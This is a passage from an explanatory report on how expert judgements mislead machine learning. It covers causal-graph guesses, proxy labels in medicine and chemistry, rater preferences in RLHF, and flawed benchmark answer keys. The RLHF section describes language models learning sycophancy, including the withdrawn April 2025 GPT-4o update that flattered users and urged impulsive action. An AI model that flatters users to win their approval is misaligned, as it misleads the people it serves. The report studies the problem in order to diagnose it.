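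3. It tests the supposedly false links first, in random order, and then the others.
4. It deletes a link only if a test finds the two variables independent.

The order of the tests matters only when data are limited, because every extra test is another chance to delete a real link by mistake. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of missing a real association, independently of the other tests. A real link then survives one test 90% of the time, but four tests only 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 66% of the time. Deleting false links early leaves each variable with fewer neighbours, so the algorithm has fewer combinations to hold fixed when it tests the real links.

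In the rain example, the expert's false claim would now do much less harm. The algorithm would test the links to rain first and keep them because it would find strong associations. Rain would remain a neighbour of the other variables, so the algorithm would run the deciding tests.

The researchers set three criteria for a safe method:

- Consistency: as the amount of data grows, the probability of recovering the true graph approaches 1, however bad the expert is.
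- Monotonic improvement: with a limited amount of data, a more accurate expert leads to better results.
- Finite-sample robustness: above some level of expert accuracy, using the guess is on average at least as good as not using it.

They prove that the level in the third criterion is 50%, so an expert is "better than random" if at least half of the expert's answers about whether two variables have a direct link are right. The proof assumes that the expert is equally accurate for linked and unlinked pairs, and that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others.

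Analysts who want to know whether an expert meets the condition should measure accuracy separately for linked and unlinked pairs, because the overall share of correct answers can be misleading. Someone who knew nothing about medicine could say "no link" for every pair in the Asia network and be right about 20 of the 28, or 71%. Their guess would put all the links in the same group, so the algorithm would test them in random order.

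Hiremath and colleagues built two versions of the method. PC-Guess follows the usual order of the PC algorithm, which tests every pair of variables with nothing held fixed, then with one other variable held fixed, then with two, and so on. If a false link can be deleted only with two variables held fixed, PC-Guess can't delete it until the third round, even if the expert spotted it at the start. gPC-Guess runs all the tests for one pair before moving on to the next, so it can use a good guess immediately. After a bad guess, however, it may run many tests that hold numerous variables fixed, and those are less reliable. Only gPC-Guess meets all three criteria for the final result. For PC-Guess, the researchers proved the second and third only for each round separately.

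In experiments with datasets of only 100 records, PC-Guess's F1 score rose by up to 5% as the expert became more accurate, and gPC-Guess's rose by up to 30%. F1 combines the share of recovered links that are real with the share of real links that are recovered. With experts who were worse than random, F1 fell by about 8%.

The larger gain, like the smaller one, is relative to the same algorithm using random guesses. On simulated data, gPC-Guess became the most accurate method only when the expert was right at least 70% of the time. If the expert is right 60% of the time, which is still better than random, analysts might do just as well with an ordinary algorithm. The benefit of expert guesses also shrinks as datasets grow, because there are fewer test errors for a better order to prevent.

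Guess2Graph is safe partly because it ignores some of what experts know. In the invented hospital, a nurse could say whether severity came before treatment, but her answer would not change any test result, so the method would leave the causal direction undecided. The guarantees also require the dataset to include every common cause. If smoking were missing from the Asia data, no order of tests could remove the false link between lung cancer and bronchitis.

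### Modelling the expert's errors

Settling what the data leave open requires some trust in the expert. *Causal Preference Elicitation* updates the probabilities of many candidate graphs as the expert answers questions, and it uses a statistical model of the expert's mistakes so that it trusts those answers only partly. For each graph, the model gives the probability that the expert would say "A causes B", "B causes A" or "no direct link".

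The method also chooses which pair to ask about next. It looks for a question on which the candidate graphs predict different answers, and on which each graph is fairly sure of its own prediction. The usefulness of a question is its expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of each graph's prediction

Uncertainty is measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit and a certain outcome has none. Suppose the two graphs of the invented hospital are equally likely, and an expert who is right 80% of the time can give only two answers. Under one graph, the chance that the expert will say severity came first is 80%, and under the other it is 20%. The average is 50%, which has one bit of uncertainty, while each prediction on its own has 0.72 bits. The difference, 0.28 bits, is how much we can expect the answer to reduce our uncertainty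 about which graph is right. Asking whether treatment affects death would not reduce it at all, because both graphs predict the same answer.

The researchers tested the method on 853 records of 11 signalling proteins. After 40 questions, the candidate graphs had about 14 fewer errors on average than at the start, measured against a reference graph of 17 arrows. On data about 50 genes, the results briefly got worse after the first few questions, and the method was clearly better than the alternatives only after about 100. A real expert might not have the patience to answer that many. In all of these tests, a program played the expert by taking answers from the reference graph and adding random errors.

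The method assumes that the expert is always more likely to give the correct answer than any other, and that answers are independent given the true graph. The second assumption is a serious weakness, because a person who repeats an answer is usually repeating the same reasoning. In the hospital example, one answer raised the probability of the favoured graph to 80%. If the same expert gives the same answer twice more, the formula raises it to 94% and then to 98%, with little basis for the extra confidence. Asking a second expert with a different background would be more informative.

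### Using an expert to settle disputes between algorithms

In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) limit an expert's influence by consulting them only when algorithms disagree. They run eight algorithms on the same data and count how many find a link between each pair of variables. If more than half do, the link goes into the final graph. If only some do, the expert decides whether it is plausible. The expert also chooses the direction of a link unless at least 90% of the algorithms that found it agree, or one of the directions would create a loop. Once the expert has answered two questions per variable, majority votes decide the rest.

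The expert in the main experiments was again a program. It correctly answered 70% of questions about whether a link existed and 90% of questions about a link's direction. On clean data, the combined method had a significantly higher F1 score than each individual algorithm in 69% to 96% of the settings, depending on the algorithm. The combined method found more of the real links, but usually also more false ones.

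Asking the expert more questions recovered more of the real links but also added more false ones. Averaged over all settings, the method recovered 40% of the real links when limited to one question for every four variables, and 59% with no limit. The share of links it reported that were real fell from 84% to 61%. One reason is that the expert counts indirect effects as links, so some of them end up in the graph as arrows.

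Tench and Demeester also tried asking the expert about links that most algorithms had found. This made the results worse on most measures, probably because the expert rejected some real links. An imperfect expert was more useful when asked only about doubtful links.

The method assumes that the expert is right more than half the time about both whether a link exists and which direction it runs. In the experiments, including an expert who was right about 50% of the time on both did no better than averaging the algorithms without an expert. The expert also cannot add a link that every algorithm missed.

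Random errors are easy to program, but people's mistakes about causes tend to follow a pattern. An expert might, for example, treat every correlation in the Asia network as a cause and so link 22 of the 28 pairs. As an arbiter between algorithms, this expert would approve almost every doubtful link, because algorithms mostly propose links between correlated variables. Under *Causal Preference Elicitation*, the expert's consistent answers would make the false links look increasingly certain. Guess2Graph would be harmed least. The six links the expert considers false connect unrelated variables, and the algorithm would delete those early anyway, so the expert's guess would add little but also do little damage. None of the three studies tested such an expert, so they may overstate the gains from using real ones.

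### Language models as stand-in experts

Experts' time is expensive, so many researchers ask large language models causal questions instead. Tench and Demeester tested GPT-5 nano, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on five networks. They asked it whether two variables were causally related, directly or indirectly, and which was the cause.

| Network | Subject | Existence correct | Direction correct |
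|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Causes of breathlessness | 68.4% | 100.0% |
| Sports | Football results | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| Property | Property investment | 43.9% | 83.9% |
| Alarm | Patient monitoring | 52.2% | 82.8% |
| SimSUM | Respiratory diseases | 76.0% | 100.0% |
| Average | | 66.4% | 93.3% |

The model was much better at judging the direction of a causal link than whether the link existed. This is useful because data often show that a link exists without showing its direction. On the property network, however, the model did worse than chance at judging whether links existed.

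Some of the model's errors may be reasonable answers. The Alarm network includes no causal link between a kinked breathing tube and a pulmonary shunt, in which blood passes through the lungs without picking up oxygen. Tench and Demeester point out that a kinked tube could reasonably lead to a shunt by reducing ventilation. A doctor might also say that the tube can cause a shunt, and that answer would be counted as wrong.

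Other features of the test probably made the model look better than it would on a new problem. The researchers left out one network because its variable names had no clear meaning, and another because many of its arrows ran from symptoms to causes. For the Alarm network, they added hints to the prompt, for example that measurements cannot cause the patient's underlying condition. Asia and Alarm are also decades old and widely published, so the model may have seen them in training. But much stronger models have come out since, and may do better on questions about existence.

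Hiremath and colleagues used a larger model from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, to supply the guess for gPC-Guess on the protein data. The guess raised the score by 15%, and the combination did better than either the model or the data-driven algorithms alone. This use of a language model is more cautious because the model's mistakes could affect only the order of the tests. The researchers cite studies in which language models produced graphs with loops, changed their answers when the wording changed, and did worse on unfamiliar subjects.

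It is unclear how much a language model would add to a human expert's judgement, because that depends on how far their errors differ. Suppose that a doctor and a model are each wrong about 30% of existence questions. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%, and about 16% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree, but 30% of those answers are wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

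None of these studies measured how often experts and language models make the same errors. There is reason to expect a good deal of overlap, since language models learn much of their medicine and engineering from texts that experts wrote. Tench and Demeester also cite research in which people and language models both confused correlation with cause. But a model is trained on text from many more fields than any one person could study, so it may identify links that a specialist would miss. Researchers could measure the overlap by asking doctors and a model whether one variable causes another, using the same pairs for both and only pairs for which trials have already established the answer, and counting how often both are wrong.

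## Bias from expert-made labels, measures and correction factors

Mistakes in labels and measurements are harder to notice than a wrong arrow in a causal graph, which another expert can see and object to. Developers usually test a model against more data labeled or measured the same way, so a model that reproduces wrong labels exactly gets a perfect score.

Developers often have no record of the quantity that matters, so they train the model on a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in its place. For example, a city that wants to repair its worst roads might train a model to predict how many complaints each road will receive. If people in some districts rarely complain, the model will rank their roads too low, however well it predicts complaints, because the city chose the wrong target.

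The city's engineers could also make a wrong correction, such as adding points to the condition score of every road in the old town because they believe builders used stronger materials there, when this is true of only a few streets. Or they might send inspectors only to main roads, which would give the model a skewed sample with little information about side streets. Depending on the error, the city would have to record something other than complaints, remove the extra points, or inspect different roads.

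### Knee pain that the X-ray grade did not explain

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. The scale gives doctors a common measure of damage, and patients with higher grades are more likely to have surgery. But many people with low grades are in severe pain. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, and earlier research had pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress. The location of the cause affects treatment, because knee surgery can't remove a cause outside the knee.

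The argument holds only if the grade reflects everything in the knee that causes pain. Doctors developed the grading scale decades ago in white British populations, so it could miss kinds of damage that are more common in other groups.

In 2021, a team of computer scientists, economists and health researchers tested this by training a neural network on a different label, the pain that patients reported in the X-rayed knee on a scale of 0 to 100. The network learned to predict this pain from the X-ray alone. The team developed it with 25,049 images from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others. They then compared Black and non-Black patients who had the same grade, and separately compared those who had the same network score.

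| Comparison | Gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points | – |
| Patients with the same radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Patients with the same network score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The difference between 9% and 43% is too large to be due to chance, but the network might have detected signs of race in the images and predicted more pain for Black patients. It could then have shrunk the gap without finding anything wrong in the knee. But its score also predicted pain among patients of the same race, so it must have learned something else as well.

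A version trained without any Black patients provides better evidence, because it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but racially mixed sets of images explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The extra share probably comes from damage that is more common among Black patients, though the networks could have gained some of it by recognising race.

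The gap remained when the team used other radiological scores, including specialists' readings of MRI scans for the patients who had them. These additional expert assessments did not expose what the grade was missing, but the patients' own reports did. The radiologists' work was still useful for steering the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image, because the team also trained it to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists look for.

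In a simulation, 11% of Black patients' knees had both severe pain and a severe grade, and so might qualify for knee replacement. The share rose to 22% when a severe network score replaced the severe grade. The team could not test whether the additional patients would benefit. Reported pain is also a proxy for how much an operation would help, which is what a surgeon wants to know. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the team could not tell which features of the knee it relied on. They suggested showing the score to doctors as an aid, along with a heatmap of the X-ray.

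### Health costs in place of health needs

Two of the same researchers had already found that a commercial product was predicting the wrong target. Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that ranks patients for these programmes by the predicted cost of their care.

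Cost was a reasonable choice because sicker people generally need more care, insurance claims record costs precisely, and the programmes aim partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries compared the accuracy of ten such algorithms by measuring how well they predicted cost.

By that standard the algorithm did well. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year on average and White patients $34,059. At any given score, the expected cost was about the same for both groups:

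E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, White]

But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on barriers such as transport, work and child care, and on discrimination and distrust of doctors. Because less spending did not mean better health, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score:

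E[illnesses | score, Black] > E[illnesses | score, White]

At the 97th percentile of scores, where the health system automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The developers had excluded race from the model's inputs, but this did not help because the racial difference was in the label, cost, and a more accurate forecast of cost would have reproduced that difference more closely.

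The researchers found the bias by linking the scores to diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. To detect the bias, a developer would have to ask whether people who need the same amount of care also receive the same amount.

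Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in two ways how much the bias affected who was selected. The first was a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could predict perfectly.

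They also trained three new models that differed only in their label. The table describes the patients that each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

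Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. This is a more realistic estimate of what relabelling alone can do than the 46.5% from the simulation. However, the selected patients accounted for a smaller share of total costs, which matters to a programme meant to save money.

Doctors could have corrected some of the bias, because the health system asked them to consider everyone above the 55th percentile. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the same number had been picked at random from patients with similar scores.

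After the study, the algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

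This is good evidence that people who understand a field can improve a model by choosing a better label. But it concerns the model's predictions and does not show how many more Black patients received help. Exposing the error took different experts and health data that the usual accuracy measure did not include. The manufacturer confirmed the finding in its own records, so it could probably have found the problem earlier by comparing patients' scores with how ill they were.

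### A race coefficient for kidney function

The cost algorithm was biased even though it left out race. The problem with the standard formula for kidney function was that specialists had deliberately included race.

Doctors assess kidneys by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product from muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. A high level suggests failing kidneys, but muscular people tend to have more creatinine too. In the studies behind the formulas, Black participants had a higher measured GFR on average than other participants of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. Specialists attributed this to greater muscle mass and added a correction, which in the 2009 formula multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for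 Black patients.

In a causal graph, this reasoning is an arrow from race to muscle mass and another from muscle mass to creatinine. The formula used race because it didn't include a measurement of muscle. Even if the average difference was real and muscle explained it, a slightly built Black patient got the same correction as a muscular one. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* also mentions concerns about how to apply the coefficient to people who identify as multiracial.

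The correction mattered most near a threshold. In the United States, people with advanced kidney disease can start accruing waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls below 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Suppose a Black patient has an estimate of 18 before the correction. Multiplying by 1.159 gives 20.9, so the patient does not qualify, although a white patient with the same blood test result, age and sex would. The Black patient would not qualify until the uncorrected estimate fell to about 17.3.

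In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, a cohort study of Black patients with chronic kidney disease, the median time for the estimated filtration rate to fall below 20 was 1.9 years shorter without the coefficient.

American medical organisations began to reconsider the coefficient in 2019. Between September 2020 and June 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology examined 26 ways of estimating GFR. It recommended a race-neutral formula. Researchers had fitted the new formula from scratch, so it lowered Black patients' estimates by less than deleting the coefficient from the old one would have.

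In 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, required race-neutral estimates of kidney function for new registrations. The change did not help people who had already joined the list late. From January 2023, transplant programmes therefore had to check whether Black candidates would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral formula, and credit them with the lost waiting time.

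A study led by Rohan Khazanchi, a resident doctor in Boston, covered 181,314 transplant candidates. According to HCPLive (2026), 21,119 of them received extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where Khazanchi works, reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly, and white patients still had the highest rate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

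Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving some people up a waiting list moves others down. But the supply was growing. *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* (2025) counts a record 28,142 kidney transplants in 2023, mostly because transplants from deceased donors increased. That growth may have offset any loss to other candidates, whose transplant rate might have risen without the policy.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that only 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre received credit for waiting time under the policy. Another 104 did not have the necessary laboratory records. People who had little contact with doctors before their kidneys failed probably have fewer old test results, so the policy may often miss those who had the least care.

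The main objection to removing the coefficient is that estimates of kidney function could become less accurate. An estimate that is too low may lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose or to diagnose kidney disease in someone who does not have it. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that deleting the coefficient from the old formula would class about 981,000 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. Some would benefit from earlier treatment and others would get a diagnosis they did not need, but the calculation does not show how many are in each group.

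The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The cohort study of waiting times found that estimates with the coefficient matched direct measurements of GFR less closely than estimates without it, and were too high near the transplant threshold. It also cites an earlier study that found larger errors without the coefficient across the range of estimates. A correction can reduce the average error over all patients while increasing it for those close to a threshold, so the best formula for one decision may not be the best for another.

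The push to change the race coefficient came from people who questioned what it meant and how it affected patients. More data of the kind used to derive it would not have settled whether race was a proper substitute for muscle mass. The task force included patients as well as specialists, and it heard testimony from trainees and community members. Studies then showed the consequences of using the coefficient, such as delayed eligibility.

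Other specialties have made similar changes. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 against considering race when interpreting lung function tests. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions are moving away from race-based tools. A formula that does not mention race can still be biased, as the cost algorithm was, so there is reason to check the results of these changes.

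### Chemists' habits in the record of reactions

A model can fail because of which cases people chose to record, even when the labels are correct and no correction factor is used. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied this in their own field, where chemists grow metal oxide crystals with the help of organic molecules called amines. Different amines lead to different structures, so one would expect chemists looking for new materials to try a wide range of them.

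A public database contained 5,010 such structures made with 415 amines, but just 70 of the amines (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures. The laboratory's own notebooks showed a similar lack of variety. Over three years, three students ran 557 reactions inspired by one published recipe, almost all at pH 8.

Chemists might prefer certain amines for good reason, so popularity alone does not show bias. To test whether the popular amines worked better, the team selected 27 of them and 28 that were rare in the database or absent from it. All were commercially available, and the popular ones were not significantly cheaper. The team then ran 548 experiments, about ten for each amine, with randomly chosen acidity and quantities. They got at least one good crystal from 17 of the popular amines (63%) and 21 of the others (75%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the experiments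 gave no sign that the popular amines worked better.

Next, the team trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones, using the same 37 amines for both. They tested the best model from each set on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines.

| Result on the test | Trained on human choices | Trained on random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 79% |
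| AUC | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Share of successful reactions predicted | 46% | 85% |

Only 41 of the test reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time. The model trained on human choices did little better because it predicted failure too often. Its predictions differed from the other model's for 23 reactions. It predicted failure for all 23, but 16 succeeded.

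The test somewhat favoured the model trained on random choices, because the test conditions were also random. That model's advantage was less clear in further experiments, where the team tried reactions that only one of the models expected to succeed. For two amines, both models had made such predictions, and the model trained on human choices was right 16 times out of 20, compared with 12 out of 20 for the other. For six more amines, only the model trained on random choices had made such predictions, and at least one reaction worked for each amine. Human choices may therefore be good enough for training a model to suggest variations on familiar recipes, but they seem less suitable for training one to find new recipes.

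Asking more chemists would probably not have exposed the skew, since they learn from the same papers and supervisors. The team needed results from experiments that chemists would not ordinarily choose, so they picked experiments at random, within physically sensible limits and centred on published recipes. For future work, they recommend that chemists use their knowledge to list all the options and exclude those that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, then choose among the rest at random.

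In *Rolling the dice again*, two of the researchers, Schrier and Norquist, later wrote that the study had changed their own laboratory. They began new projects by finding the working limits of each variable, and used robots to run more reactions. They think random choice is better than relying on people's habits, though they don't consider it the best way to build a dataset.

Running more experiments does not automatically remove the skew. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* draws on 66,000 experiments, but most involve difficult reactions that chemists submitted after a first attempt failed. Easy reactions are therefore underrepresented, whereas published collections tend to leave out failed reactions. Someone who combined the two without knowing this could mistake a difference in how chemists selected the reactions for a difference in chemistry.

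*Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* calls chemists' preference for familiar conditions a rational strategy because it makes success more likely. Choices that make sense for each chemist can thus make the shared record less useful for training models. According to *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, models trained on such records can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar molecules, and standard uncertainty estimates do not show when missing examples are the cause.

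## Expert ratings and answer keys for language models

There is often no recorded outcome that shows whether a language model's answer was good, so developers rely on people's judgements in both training and testing. In training, people compare answers, score them or write criteria for scoring them, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. In testing, experts write reference answers, and developers count how often the model's answers match them. Mistakes in the training judgements affect how the model behaves, and mistakes in the reference answers mislead people about how well it performs.

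### How a rater's habit becomes a model's habit

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For a model that gives medical advice, it might go as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to a patient's question, and a doctor picks the better one.
2. The developers collect thousands of such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict the doctors' choices.
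3. The language model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. The developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They repeat the last two steps many times without asking a doctor again.

In a common type of reward model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

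Training can turn a slight preference among expert raters into a strong one in the language model. Suppose two answers are equally accurate but one agrees with the patient's own theory, and doctors pick the agreeable one 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices by scoring agreeable answers 0.405 points higher. Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. The language model then does best by multiplying its original odds of agreeing by e<sup>0.405/β</sup>, where β is the strength of the penalty. If it originally agreed half the time, it would agree 60% of the time at β = 1, matching the doctors. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, it would agree 88% of the time.

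Experts can also write explicit criteria, which a person or another language model uses to score each answer. Criteria are easier to inspect than a reward model, but they can encourage agreement too. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) selected 20 values that might lead an automated judge to favour agreement, including supportiveness and empathy. They trained a small model on criteria that either emphasised or played down these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points more common with the criteria that emphasised them. An automated process wrote the criteria, so the experiment does not show how experts would have worded them.

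### Whether raters reward agreement

Agreeing with a user is often the right response, because the user is often right. Researchers call agreement sycophancy when the facts or the situation do not justify it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta checked three public collections of human choices for a preference for agreement. They used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was, and its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the majority view of three people on 92% of 299 examples.

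| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The researchers call this preference weak and note that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. But training can amplify a weak preference, and people sometimes rewarded agreement with false claims. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, they preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

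These raters were members of the public, so the figures do not show whether doctors or engineers reward agreement as much. Experts are probably better at noticing when a user is wrong, though they could still favour answers that match their own views.

Sycophancy may also have sources other than raters. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), most earlier evidence that preference training strengthens sycophancy is observational. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models without further training.

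### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary ChatGPT users. A thumbs-up is a proxy label for a useful answer, but people sometimes give one for being told they are right. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company does not say whose judgements the primary signal came from, so we cannot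 tell whether expert raters had helped to prevent sycophancy.

Expert testers at OpenAI, who had experience designing model behaviour, tried the update before release, and some said it felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases even when the measurements looked good.

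OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the model and as evidence for releasing it, so a trial that measured approval was unlikely to catch a model that had learned to win approval by flattery. The expert testers were more likely to catch the problem because they judged the model against OpenAI's own standards, but their warning was vague and easy to outweigh.

### How often physicians agree with one another

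Experts' ratings are more useful if other experts would give the same ones. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, offers a large dataset on this. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and a grader marks it as met or not met. For example, an answer might gain points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

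In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians applied 34 criteria to 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case, and disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two people who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. The physicians disagreed only about a third less often.

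Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Consistent differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes differences in the quality of the answers and differences of opinion about particular cases.

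Clearer questions might help more. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times higher when a question was ambiguous or lacked context than when it involved no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Agreement can also depend on which model's answers the physicians are judging. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, two separate groups of physicians graded the same answers to 250 cases. On an agreement score where 1 is perfect, the three models with the highest agreement fell below 0.6 in 5% to 7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 fell below 0.6 in more than 28%. Developers should therefore not assume that agreement measured on one model's answers will hold for another's.

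### Wrong answers in expert-written tests

Suppose that a test has 100 questions and that the reference answers to ten of them are wrong. A model that is always right scores 90%. Another model gets 85 of the 90 sound questions right and gives the same wrong answer as the key on eight of the other ten. It scores 93%, although at most 87 of its answers are right. In general:

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

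Here e is the share of reference answers that are wrong, a is the model's accuracy on questions with correct reference answers, and m is how often it reproduces the wrong ones. A model could reproduce them because its training data included the test or other texts with the same mistakes.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors could generally submit a question only if leading models failed it. This rule favours questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail.

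Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer and nearly all of those passed, about 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%, would have wrong answers. Human reviewers then chose among the questions and helped refine them, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to fully verify every solution.

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had answers that published research showed to be wrong or misleading.

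The test's makers arranged their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if they had counted a question as disputed whenever one expert dissented. They argue that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders cannot easily check against the literature. Across all subjects, they estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers.

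*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports similar problems in physics, where 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

Several groups have tried to repair the test. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of chemistry and biology questions. The test's makers paid people to report errors and announced a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores.

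One of the errors concerned a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what fraction of the pieces would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. In theory all of them would be, but the question's writer knew that computations on real hardware have tiny numerical differences, and so gave the wrong reference answer, "less than 1".

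### Coding tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench measures a model's programming ability by having it fix a problem in a real software project and then running hidden tests on its solution. These tests serve as the answer key, but developers wrote most of them to check one particular fix, so they can reject other fixes that work.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or at least 16% of the whole test. In one flawed task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name did not appear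 in the task description.

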